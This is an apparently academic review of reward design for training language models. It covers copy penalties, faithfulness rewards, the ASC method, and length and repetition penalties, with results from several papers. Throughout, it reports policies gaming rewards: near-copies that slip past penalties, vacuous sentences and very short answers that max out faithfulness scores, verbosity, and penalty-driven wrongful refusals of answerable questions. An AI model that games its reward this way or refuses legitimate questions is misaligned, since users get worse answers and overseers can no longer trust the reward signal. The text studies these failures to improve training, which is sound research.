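A penalty of 0.5 is large enough to reduce the reward for an exact copy with a typical score to zero, since the model averaged SARI scores of about 43 and 48 on two Catalan test sets before training. But the reward can't fall below zero, so a copy never scores lower than a worthless output. The policy therefore has no incentive to produce worthless outputs to avoid the penalty.

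A sentence can reuse names, technical terms and quotations from the prompt without triggering the penalty, because changing a single word elsewhere in the sentence is enough to avoid it. This also makes the penalty easy to evade, since a policy can copy a sentence and change only a comma.

The length factor catches some of these near-copies. If the output is more than five words longer than the human version, the factor is:

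P_len = exp(−4 × excess words / words in the human version)

Suppose an editor cut a 30-word sentence to 20 words. A near-copy of the original is ten words too long and keeps about 14% of its reward. If the editor reworded the sentence without shortening it, the same near-copy keeps its full reward. The factor also drops abruptly. With a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, but a 26-word output keeps 30%.

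The condition on the human simplification is meant to protect sentences that need no change, but it can rarely have applied. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues used a dataset with ten human versions of each sentence, treated each pair of source and version as a separate training example, and removed pairs that were nearly identical. If one editor had left a sentence unchanged, the filter would almost certainly have removed that pair. The model would then have seen the sentence only with versions that changed it, and would have lost 0.5 for leaving it unchanged as that editor had.

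After training on the English data, SARI rose from 47.75 to 50.41 on one Catalan test set and from 43.31 to 44.50 on the other. Training on Catalan and Spanish translations of the data helped only on the first. These results don't isolate the effect of the copy penalty, because there was no run without it. The fault Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues had observed beforehand was that the model didn't stop writing. The share of outputs that triggered the length factor fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%, which is good evidence that training fixed that fault. They give no such figure for copying, and the copy penalty seems to have been a precaution.

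### Reasoning that repeats the answer

A model can also gain reward by copying text other than the prompt. In Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, a model watches a film clip and speaks the next line as one of the characters. It first describes what it sees, then reasons about it, then gives the line. One part of the reward measures how useful the description and reasoning are by how much they raise the probability of the reference line under a second model, whose weights stay fixed during training.

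A policy could raise this score by writing its line into the reasoning in advance. If the line is close to the reference, the second model will assign the reference a higher probability, even though no reasoning has taken place. Wang and colleagues therefore delete the reasoning sentences that copy the policy's line before they calculate the score. They then subtract the share of sentences that were copied, so one copied sentence out of five lowers the score by 0.2.

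A sentence counts as copied if it meets any of three conditions:

- it shares a run of four words with the answer
- it shares a run of three words, and more than half of the answer's words appear in it in the same order
- more than 80% of the answer's words appear in it in the same order

Wang and colleagues chose not to look for paraphrases because useful reasoning should be related in meaning to the answer. They also gave the maximum penalty of 1 to a model that writes no reasoning, so that it can't avoid the penalty that way.

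The third condition works poorly for very short answers, which are common in film dialogue. If the answer is "Run, Sam!", the rule would flag "Frodo wants to run but fears for Sam" because it contains both words in order, although the sentence is ordinary reasoning about the scene. This example is invented, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the rule wrongly flags reasoning.

They did train a model without this whole part of the reward, and the average rating from a judging model fell from 73.1 to 69.9 out of 100. This change removed both the measure of usefulness and the copy penalty, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

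### When several penalties add up

The schemes so far use one copy penalty, sometimes with a limit on length. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) kept adding penalties as new problems appeared. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. A post earned more reward the closer it was in meaning to past posts that had done well.

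In the first long run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight rollouts for a prompt were the same, typically the article's title followed by its link, both copied from the prompt. An existing echo penalty discouraged the model from repeating the full prompt but didn't stop these shorter copies.

Krishnan and Evans explain that identical outputs produce no update, which makes them safe under the training process. Equal rewards do explain why the policy kept copying, as in the collapse into hedging described earlier, but not why it started, because a policy isn't rewarded for receiving no update. It more likely started because the short copies received a steady moderate reward and were rarely penalised.

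The next penalties seem to have repeatedly replaced one unwanted behaviour with another. Krishnan and Evans penalised rollouts that were too similar to each other, and the model began to repeat phrases within a single post. They penalised that too. As the penalties accumulated, the model started to repeat its prompts, and eventually it output the system prompt, the standing instructions that came with every task.

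They conclude that the combined penalties had overwhelmed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, so familiar text became the safest output. This is plausible, but the figures they give for the penalties are inconsistent:

| Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2–0.3 |
| Rollouts too similar to each other | 0.1 |
| Repetition within a post | 0.15–0.2 |
| Other repetitive patterns | 0.2 |
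| Empty output | 0.2 |

Krishnan and Evans list these as the initial penalties and say the penalties totalled up to 0.85. But 0.85 is the sum of the lowest values, and the highest values add up to 1.0. An empty output can't also echo the prompt, so a single post could lose at most 0.8. They then say they solved the problem by reducing the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85, which is the same total they gave for the penalties that caused it.

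The listed amounts may be the reduced ones, since most of them also appear in the description of the training set-up. If so, the solution breaks the rule that Krishnan and Evans draw from it: the combined penalties should not exceed half of the typical positive reward. That limit is at most 0.4.

It is also unclear why echoing was safe if the model lost 0.2 to 0.3 for it. The penalty may not have applied to copying from the system prompt, or it may have been smaller than the combined penalties an original post risked. Krishnan and Evans reworded the system prompt and reduced the penalties, but did not test the two changes separately. Their report is a useful warning against adding penalties without checking their total against the reward, but it doesn't establish a safe ratio of penalties to reward.

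### Separating relevant from irrelevant copying

Fang and colleagues acted on their finding that correct reasoning copies selectively. They divide each prompt into key evidence, which the model needs in order to answer, and distractors, which are everything else. Their method, called GEAR, applies to the reasoning and leaves the final answer to an accuracy check:

R = accuracy + 0.1 × Overlap(y, key evidence) − 0.3 × Overlap(y, distractors)

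Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 40% of the 3-grams in the reasoning come from the key evidence and 10% from distractors, a correct answer earns 1 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 1.01. With 20% from the evidence and 40% from distractors, a correct answer earns 0.90.

Because the penalty is graded, a false flag lowers the reward only slightly. If the reasoning mentions one name from a distractor, and the name fills a single 3-gram out of 2,000, the reward falls by 0.00015. A flat penalty would deduct the full amount. Fang and colleagues also exempt n-grams that occur in both parts of the prompt, so mentioning a name from the key evidence incurs no penalty even if the distractors repeat it.

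The weights are small enough that a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1. But when the rollouts in a group are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only in the overlap terms, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences, as it does with any small penalty.

The method needs labels for the key evidence. Two of the training sources are artificial puzzles, and the programs that generate them record which facts matter. For ordinary documents, Fang and colleagues first choose one to three passages at random, then have a language model write a question that those passages answer. A model then answers the question from the passages alone, and they keep the question only if this answer matches the reference answer.

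This check confirms that the chosen passages are sufficient, but not that the rest of the document is irrelevant. If another paragraph states the same fact in different words, it counts as a distractor, and a model that quotes it to check its answer loses reward.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with each part of the reward separately and with both together, a comparison not available for any other scheme in this section. The scores below are for prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Ruler tests retrieval, LongBench-v2 tests general comprehension, BrowseComp-LC tests combining information from long web documents, and GraphWalks tests following paths through a network described in text.

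| Training reward | Ruler | LongBench-v2 | BrowseComp-LC | GraphWalks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.4 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 85.0 | 68.7 |
| Accuracy only | 91.5 | 55.9 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 78.5 |
| Accuracy and evidence bonus | 87.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| Accuracy and distractor penalty | 87.0 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| All three | 96.4 | 58.6 | 79.1 | 90.9 | 81.3 |

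The penalty by itself lowered the average by 6.5 points compared with training on accuracy alone. LongBench-v2 hardly changed, but BrowseComp-LC fell by almost 12 points, and GraphWalks fell below its level before training. A model that follows a path through a network has to write down the names of the points it reaches, so a general reluctance to copy would be especially harmful on GraphWalks.

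The bonus alone also did harm. On Ruler, it doubled the reasoning length of a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, and slightly raised overlap with the prompt, from 35.7% to 36.6%. A policy can earn this bonus by copying the whole prompt, since a full copy includes the evidence. With the penalty added, overlap fell to 27.0% and reasoning length to 2,066 tokens.

The full reward gave all three models tested their best average, beating accuracy-only training by 1.5 to 2.8 points on the shorter prompts and by 2.1 to 4.6 points on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The scores have no error ranges, so chance may account for part of the smaller gains. When Fang and colleagues reduced the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.1, the average for Qwen3.5-9B fell to 78.4, no better than training on accuracy alone. Raising the weight to 0.5 gave 80.5.

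Fang and colleagues say the penalty alone gave a poor result because it discouraged all copying, useful or not. The formula doesn't penalise copying from the key evidence, so their explanation requires the model to have generalised from the copying that was penalised to copying of every kind. That could happen if the model can't yet tell evidence from distractors, so that its reasoning tends to contain both or neither. Their comparison of copying rates leaves out the run with the penalty alone, so it can't show whether the model stopped quoting the evidence it needed.

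## Does penalising copying make answers better?

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained each of four models with and without a copy penalty. The models answer questions from retrieved documents. In the model they studied most closely, the penalty cut copying by more than two thirds, but the model also began to refuse most questions and its answers got worse. Results for the other three models were mixed. The paper is a preprint, and Pham and colleagues propose a competing method in it.

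### The task and the reward

Each prompt contains a question and up to five passages. The model has to write a complete answer in its own words, using only these passages, and say so if they don't contain the answer. Copying therefore breaks an instruction here, though it wouldn't in every application.

The proxy reward measures faithfulness, meaning how far the passages back up the answer. A second model, the checker, reads each sentence and estimates the probability that the passages support it. A sentence counts as supported at a probability of 0.5 or more, and the reward is:

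R = supported sentences / all sentences

An answer can score well on this measure without telling the reader much, so Pham and colleagues also sort sentences by where they come from and what they add:

- A sentence is copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
- A sentence is authored if it is not copied.
- A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it with only the question to go on. "The song was released" is vacuous as an answer to a question about a song.

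### Why the reward favours copying

Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for the authored ones. The reward is then:

R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Writing ρ (rho) for the share of copied sentences, n_c / n, gives:

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

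If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, each sentence the model copies instead of writing raises the expected reward. With invented acceptance rates of s_c = 0.97 for copied sentences and s_a = 0.89 for authored ones, answers with no copying would average 0.89, half-copied answers 0.93, and fully copied answers 0.97. The average rises even though the model has not become more reliable at writing its own sentences.

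When Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. The gap was proportionally larger when people labelled a separate collection of answers. They found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap isn't a quirk of the checker. The reward therefore reflects the fact that quoting is safer than paraphrasing. Pham and colleagues object that a copied sentence gets its reliability from the source, so it can't show whether the model can support what it writes itself.

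Researchers on summarisation had met the same problem earlier. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) suspected that methods for making summaries more faithful worked mainly by making them copy more. To check, they sorted a dataset of news headlines by how many of each headline's words came from the article, split it into quarters, and trained a model on each quarter without using any method to improve faithfulness. People then judged whether the generated headlines were faithful to the articles.

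| Model | Words taken from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

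The first four rows form a curve showing how much copying alone can raise faithfulness. Loss Truncation, a published method that drops the training examples the model fits worst, scores almost four points higher on faithfulness than the model trained on all the data. But it also copies more, and a straight line between the third and fourth rows gives about 87.8% faithfulness at the same amount of copying, so its gain is no larger than one would expect from copying alone.

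Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the headlines written by the four quarter models, keeps those that a trained classifier labels faithful, and picks the one that copies least. Its headlines copied much less than those of the model trained on all the data and were about as faithful, so reducing copying doesn't have to make headlines less faithful.

More copying doesn't always make a summary worse. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded a model when a classifier judged that the article implied its summary. In the version with the weaker KL penalty, the share of summary words found in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, and the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. Yet human raters found 56.6% of these summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27.3%, and judged that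 more of them covered the important points. Penalising every increase in copying might have prevented some of that improvement.

### What the penalty did to Qwen3.5-9B

Pham and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. Their copy penalty changes the reward to:

R′ = R − λ · c(y)

Here c(y) is the share of the answer's words that are in sequences of five or more words from the passages. The run with the copy penalty also used a KL penalty, at the same weight as the run labelled "GRPO with KL" in the table below, so the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the copy penalty. All figures are for ASQA. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text, and the vacuous share counts only supported authored sentences.

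| Training | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100 by teaching the policy to give very short answers, 81% of which contained no sentence the policy had written itself. With a KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty then removed most of the copying, but refusals rose to almost two thirds of all answers and exact match fell by half.

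Many of these refusals were wrong. For example, when asked what Linux is and why it is popular, the penalised policy replied that the passages did not contain the answer, even though they described Linux as an operating system widely used for web hosting. Across all four models and five test sets, a judging model found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of refusals by policies trained with the copy penalty, compared with about 15% for the untrained models.

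The formulas made refusing attractive. The average reward could reach 92.0 with so many refusals only if the checker accepted most of them as supported. An accepted refusal earns the maximum reward of 1 and loses nothing to the copy penalty, because it copies nothing. A fully supported answer also earns 1 before the penalty, but if it takes 40% of its words from the passages, it loses 0.4λ and scores lower than the refusal.

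The weight λ was 0.071 for this model, so that loss is less than 0.03. But the version of GRPO that Pham and colleagues used divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which magnifies the loss when the rewards are otherwise equal. In a group with seven fully supported answers of this kind and one accepted refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each answer gets about −0.4. Pham and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows from their method.

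Besides refusing, models can earn a high reward by writing sentences that say very little. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with plain GRPO and no copy penalty, ended up writing sentences such as "A film was made." It reached a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5%. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar failure in models trained to reason, which produced correct but uninformative steps when each step was rewarded for being faithful to the source. A faithfulness reward can evidently be exploited in several ways besides copying, and a penalty on copying does not prevent the others.

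### How Pham and colleagues chose the weight

They set λ to the gap s_c − s_a, measured on the model's own answers to the training questions. If c(y) is treated as equal to ρ, the penalised reward becomes:

R′ = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a − λ)

The smallest weight that removes the incentive to copy is λ = s_c − s_a, which makes the term in brackets zero. In the illustration above, this weight would be 0.08. Every answer would then average 0.89 however much it copied, while an accepted refusal would still earn 1.

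One weakness of the calculation is that c(y) counts words while ρ counts sentences. An authored sentence that contains the full name of a court or a treaty may include a run of five copied words, and the policy is penalised for that run even though the sentence doesn't count as copied. The penalty therefore discourages some of the writing it should protect. The calculation also errs in the other direction on ASQA, where the gap in the untrained model's answers was about 0.11, well above the λ of 0.071. By the formula, copying should still have increased the reward slightly there, but it collapsed.

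Pham and colleagues expect a larger weight to do worse because it would push the policy further from the passages, and they cite the refusals as a sign that this was already happening. The argument is reasonable, since a larger weight widens the gap between a refusal and any answer that reuses the passages' wording. But they didn't test a larger or smaller weight, and they didn't try the copy penalty with a reward that gives refusals nothing, which would have closed the most damaging gap. Their result is therefore evidence against adding this penalty to this reward, but not against copy penalties in general.

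### The other three models

Only Qwen3.5-9B collapsed into refusal. The next table compares training with and without the copy penalty for each model, with the KL penalty in both cases. Refusals and supported authored sentences are averaged over five test sets, and exact match is measured on ASQA only.

| Model | Refusals without → with | Supported authored sentences per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
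| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.3% → 79.7% | 2.03 → 1.22 | 41.8% → 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.9% → 28.1% | 1.59 → 2.30 | 36.2% → 36.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% → 7.0% | 1.10 → 1.41 | 34.5% → 28.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% → 7.5% | 0.89 → 1.23 | 32.4% → 25.8% |

The copy penalty made three of the four models write more in their own words, as intended. With the penalty, Qwen3.5-4B refused less often and wrote more supported sentences of its own. The Llama models also wrote more such sentences, but their answers became shorter and contained fewer of the expected facts. Each run was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two Qwen models.

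Whole answers scored worse with the copy penalty. Two judging models compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, and a tie counted as half a win. Averaged over all models and test sets, policies trained with the KL penalty alone won about 44% of comparisons under one judge and 43% under the other. With the copy penalty, these figures fell to 35% and 31%. The policies also conveyed fewer of the key points in the reference answers, down from 42% to 31%.

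### Giving credit only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests: it must not be copied, it must not be vacuous, and the passages must support it. For a sentence that passes the first two, the credit depends on the checker's probability p:

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

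The reward is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. A sentence that the checker barely accepts, at p = 0.6, receives about 0.26, and one at p = 0.9 receives about 0.85. A policy therefore gets more reward for writing sentences that the checker accepts with confidence.

ASC also changes the advantage, which under GRPO is the same for every sentence in an answer. In the untrained models' answers, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it moved in either direction, and 75.5% of the authored sentences that were supported and not vacuous. The difference is too small to teach the policy which kind to write. ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's eight answers:

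advantage = (the sentence's credit − the mean credit) / the standard deviation of the credits

An example that Pham and colleagues use to criticise GRPO shows the effect. Answer A has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and earns R = 1. Answer B has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one, and earns R = 2/3. If no sentence is vacuous and the checker is certain about each supported one, the advantages are:

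| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A: two authored, supported | +1 | +0.7 |
| A: one copied, supported | +1 | −1.4 |
| B: two authored, supported | −1 | +0.7 |
| B: one authored, unsupported | −1 | −1.4 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good ones, whereas ASC reinforces all four good sentences and discourages the copied one. ASC in effect penalises copying, although it subtracts nothing from the reward and has no weight to tune. A copied sentence gets zero credit, which becomes a negative advantage whenever another sentence in the group earns credit. ASC also does not distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented claim.

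ASC leads to fewer refusals than the copy penalty. A refusal such as "The passages do not contain the answer" is usually vacuous or unsupported, so ASC gives it no reward. With ASC, Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell to an average of 0.2% over the five test sets.

### What ASC gained

Across the 20 combinations of model and test set, ASC cut the share of authored sentences that the passages don't support by a median of 38%, according to a judging model not used in training. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%. The other trained policies cut that share of unsupported sentences by 31–36%, so ASC's lead on this measure is small. But in nearly every case they also copied more, refused more or wrote less, which ASC never did to a notable degree.

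A low error rate can be misleading when a model refuses most questions. On Qwen3.5-9B, the copy penalty had the lowest average error rate, at 0.9% compared with 2.9% for ASC, because the model trained with it refused four in five questions and so made few claims that could be wrong.

The number of supported authored sentences is a fairer measure, but ASC rewards nearly the same thing, so a gain on it was to be expected. The comparison of whole answers is more independent, and there ASC only matched the untrained models, with win rates of 51% and 49% under the two judges. It beat a version that rewards every supported sentence, copied or not, by 51.5% to 48.5% under one judge and by slightly less under the other. Discouraging copying therefore made little difference to how good the answers seemed to judges who were told to treat quotation as neither a merit nor a fault.

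The evidence that doesn't depend on a judging model comes from two human annotators, who didn't know which policy had written each sentence. For each of 250 open-ended questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they checked one randomly chosen authored sentence per policy. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, against 33.2% of the untrained model's, a reduction of about 25% that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The judging model had reported a reduction of about 38% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same test set, so the automatic figures may somewhat overstate the improvement.

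The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC to the untrained model in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, with the rest tied. A split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if they had no real preference. They preferred ASC to the model trained with the KL penalty alone by 28 to 14, which is stronger evidence.

ASC did worse on questions that the passages don't answer. The untrained model often refused these correctly, but the ASC-trained model answered most of them anyway. The judging model usually rated the refusal higher, so ASC won only 32% of those comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals, but they haven't tried it.

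### What the copy test adds

Pham and colleagues removed or replaced parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B to see which ones matter. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

| Version | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
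| Without the copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21.3% | 19.1% |
| With one advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25.1% | 18.3% |
| With all-or-nothing credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 20.9% | 12.8% |

The copy test doesn't seem to be the reason the model's own sentences are more reliable, because their error rate was slightly lower without it. Pham and colleagues discount that lower rate, since a policy that copies more may leave the risky statements in the source's wording. The test did clearly replace quotation with the model's own text. Pham and colleagues didn't ask judges or annotators to compare answers produced with and without the test, so we don't know whether readers would notice an improvement.

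The vacuity test has a clearer benefit. Without it, the error rate on questions written by experts rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Comparing sentences instead of whole answers and giving graded credit also seem to help. However, small differences in the table may be due to chance, since two runs of full ASC that differed only in their random seed had error rates of 4.5% and 3.4% on ASQA.

The version without the vacuity test gives credit for an accepted refusal, yet the policy still wrote 2.9 supported authored sentences per answer, so it can't have refused on a large scale. One likely reason is that ASC doesn't penalise an authored sentence for an occasional borrowed phrase. A good answer can therefore score as well as a refusal, whereas under the copy penalty it scores slightly lower.

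A policy could exploit the copy test by copying slightly less than half of each sentence. This doesn't seem to have happened, since 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences were just below the threshold, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models. Close paraphrases still pass the test, but ASC wrote fewer of them than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations. All the models had nine billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might learn exploits that these did not.

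### When quotation is the right answer

In a hypothetical example, a tenant asks what a lease says about notice. The best reply may be the clause itself: "The tenant must give sixty days' written notice before leaving." ASC gives this sentence no credit, the same as it would give a made-up notice period. A paraphrase that says "two months" earns credit if the checker accepts it, although two months and sixty days aren't always the same. The same problem would arise with the dose on a medicine label or the wording of a law.

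Some researchers train models to copy more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that copied text serves as its own evidence. They focus on medicine, where patients, and even doctors faced with a rare disease, may be unable to tell whether a paraphrase is true to its source. They compared six models on 839 questions and found that the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements.

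Long and colleagues then used Direct Preference Optimization to train models to prefer answers with a lot of copied text. On a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B followed the passages 92.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the best competing method. They trained it on only 365 samples, compared with 18,000 for that competitor. But where the right answer was known, they appended it to the best copying response and appended wrong answers to the other copying responses, so the models may have learned from the answers as well as from the copying. A model that follows passages this closely will also repeat their mistakes.

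A copied answer can be accurate but unhelpful. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) compared four search engines that write answers with citations. Bing Chat's citations supported its statements most often, 89.5% of the time, but people rated its answers the least useful. YouChat had the lowest rate of citation support, at 63.6%, and the highest usefulness rating. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution. The correlation between citation support and usefulness was −0.96, though this is based on only four systems, whose average usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62.

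How much ASC loses by discouraging quotation depends on whether the model's own sentences are good enough to replace the quoted ones. In Pham and colleagues' tests, they generally were. The unsupported share of all sentences, copied and authored, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations. For Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended questions, for example, it fell from 27.4% to 20.6%. But every prompt asked for the model's own words, so the tests don't cover cases where the reader needs the exact text.

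Pham and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that, where an application prefers verbatim quotation, an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces it. Their results make that doubtful. The ordinary reward without a KL penalty produced quotations, but the answers were 14 words long and contained little more than a quarter of the expected facts. To quote usefully, the policy must choose the right passage, and it doesn't learn to do that from a reward for support alone. The bonus that Fang and colleagues give for copying key evidence comes closer, but it needs labels identifying that evidence.

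## What do penalties on length, repetition and format do to good answers?

A program can measure an answer's length, repetition and format without understanding the answer, so penalties on these features are easy to apply. But good answers can also be long, repetitive or badly formatted. In the most informative experiment on length, moderate penalties shortened answers with little loss of accuracy, while the strongest penalties reduced accuracy mostly on harder problems. The evidence on format is mixed, and there is very little on repetition.

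### Why models write long answers

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call verbosity the most common form of reward hacking in practice, and attribute it largely to human raters who prefer longer answers. The preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of their test pairs. Their ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer in 86.8% of pairs where it was longer, but in only 39.3% of pairs where it was shorter, which is worse than chance.

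The simplest remedy subtracts an amount for every token, where L(y) is the number of tokens in the answer:

R′ = R − α · L(y)

Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar average lengths, because their judge, GPT-4, also tends to favour long answers. The penalty improved quality at a given length, but changing the reward model worked better. They gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to track length and the other to ignore it, and used only the second in reinforcement learning. This reward model was right in 82.4% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 45.4% where it was shorter, so some bias remained. Its overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

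Answers can also get longer when they are graded against an answer key instead of by a rater. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that responses kept getting longer during training even on simple questions that the model had answered correctly on its first rollout. A length penalty can limit this kind of growth without suppressing reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), final answers grew rapidly when the model was trained without a length penalty, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter.

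### What a stronger length penalty costs

For tasks with an answer key, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the penalty, which applies only to correct answers:

R = 1 − γ · L(y) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

*PACE* (2026) derives a limit on γ, the penalty per token. If the shortest correct solution to a problem takes L tokens, its reward is positive only when γ is below 1/L. At γ = 0.0002, a 1,000-token solution earns 0.8, but a 10,000-token solution earns −1, which is less than the 0 for an empty answer. For the longer solution to earn a positive reward, γ must be below 0.0001. At that level, 500 tokens of padding on an easy problem reduce the reward by less than 0.05. The hardest problems therefore limit the penalty on all the others, as they did with false flags.

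Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, avoided negative rewards by giving shorter correct answers a bonus:

R = 1 + α / √L(y) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

This acts as a length penalty because only differences in reward between rollouts affect training. With α = 4, doubling an answer from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.08, and doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 lowers it by about 0.01. Long solutions to hard problems therefore lose little. Every correct answer still outscores every wrong one by more than 1.

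Ling and colleagues trained two reasoning models on 3,200 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. They tested the models on GSM8K, the harder MATH500, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens for the larger, seven-billion-parameter model. Each result for the trained model is an average over three training runs.

| Penalty strength α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
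|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| 1 | 91.6%, 429 | 91.2%, 2,015 | 55.0%, 9,301 |
| 4 | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9%, 139 | 88.5%, 1,362 | 50.7%, 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6%, 133 | 78.9%, 816 | 42.3%, 7,242 |

With the length penalty at α = 4, GSM8K answers shrank by 87% and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while AIME accuracy barely changed. At α = 10, accuracy fell by 5 points on GSM8K, 13.5 on MATH500 and 12.4 on AIME. AIME had only 30 problems, so a change of a point or two is not meaningful, but 12.4 points is nearly four problems. The policy was trained only on grade-school problems, where it learned to answer briefly, and it then did the same on harder problems.

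The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved at moderate settings. At α = 2, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.2% and its AIME accuracy from 27.7% to 33.3%. At α = 30, AIME accuracy fell to 21.7%. Ling and colleagues report no training run without the length term, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general. Their training also cut answers off at 2,000 tokens and usually counted the truncated answers as wrong, which penalised long answers even at the lowest α.

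Much of the reduction in length on easy problems came from leaving out the separate thinking passage that these models normally write first. After training, only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K answers included this passage, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME. The model had learned, to some extent, when it could skip this step.

Ling and colleagues also tried GRPO but abandoned it, because dividing by the standard deviation magnified the small differences in reward between correct answers. Answers then shrank very quickly, and the model was optimised for length rather than accuracy.

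A hard limit on length can also favour guessing over a long attempt at a hard problem. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to an answer that exceeds the maximum length and 0 to a wrong answer within it. Leaving aside the paper's smaller length adjustments, a long attempt has a positive average reward only if it ends in a correct answer more often than it overruns. If long attempts succeed 20% of the time and overrun 40% of the time, their average reward is negative, so a quick guess is better even if it is wrong.

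### When good answers repeat themselves

Models sometimes fall into loops and write the same sentence over and over. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVL-Guard*, trained a model to detect forged text, images and video, and added this term to the reward to discourage loops:

R_rep = −(1 − distinct 3-grams / all 3-grams)

The formula catches real loops. If a model writes a sentence of 20 different words ten times, the output has 198 three-word sequences but only 20 distinct ones, so the penalty is 0.90.

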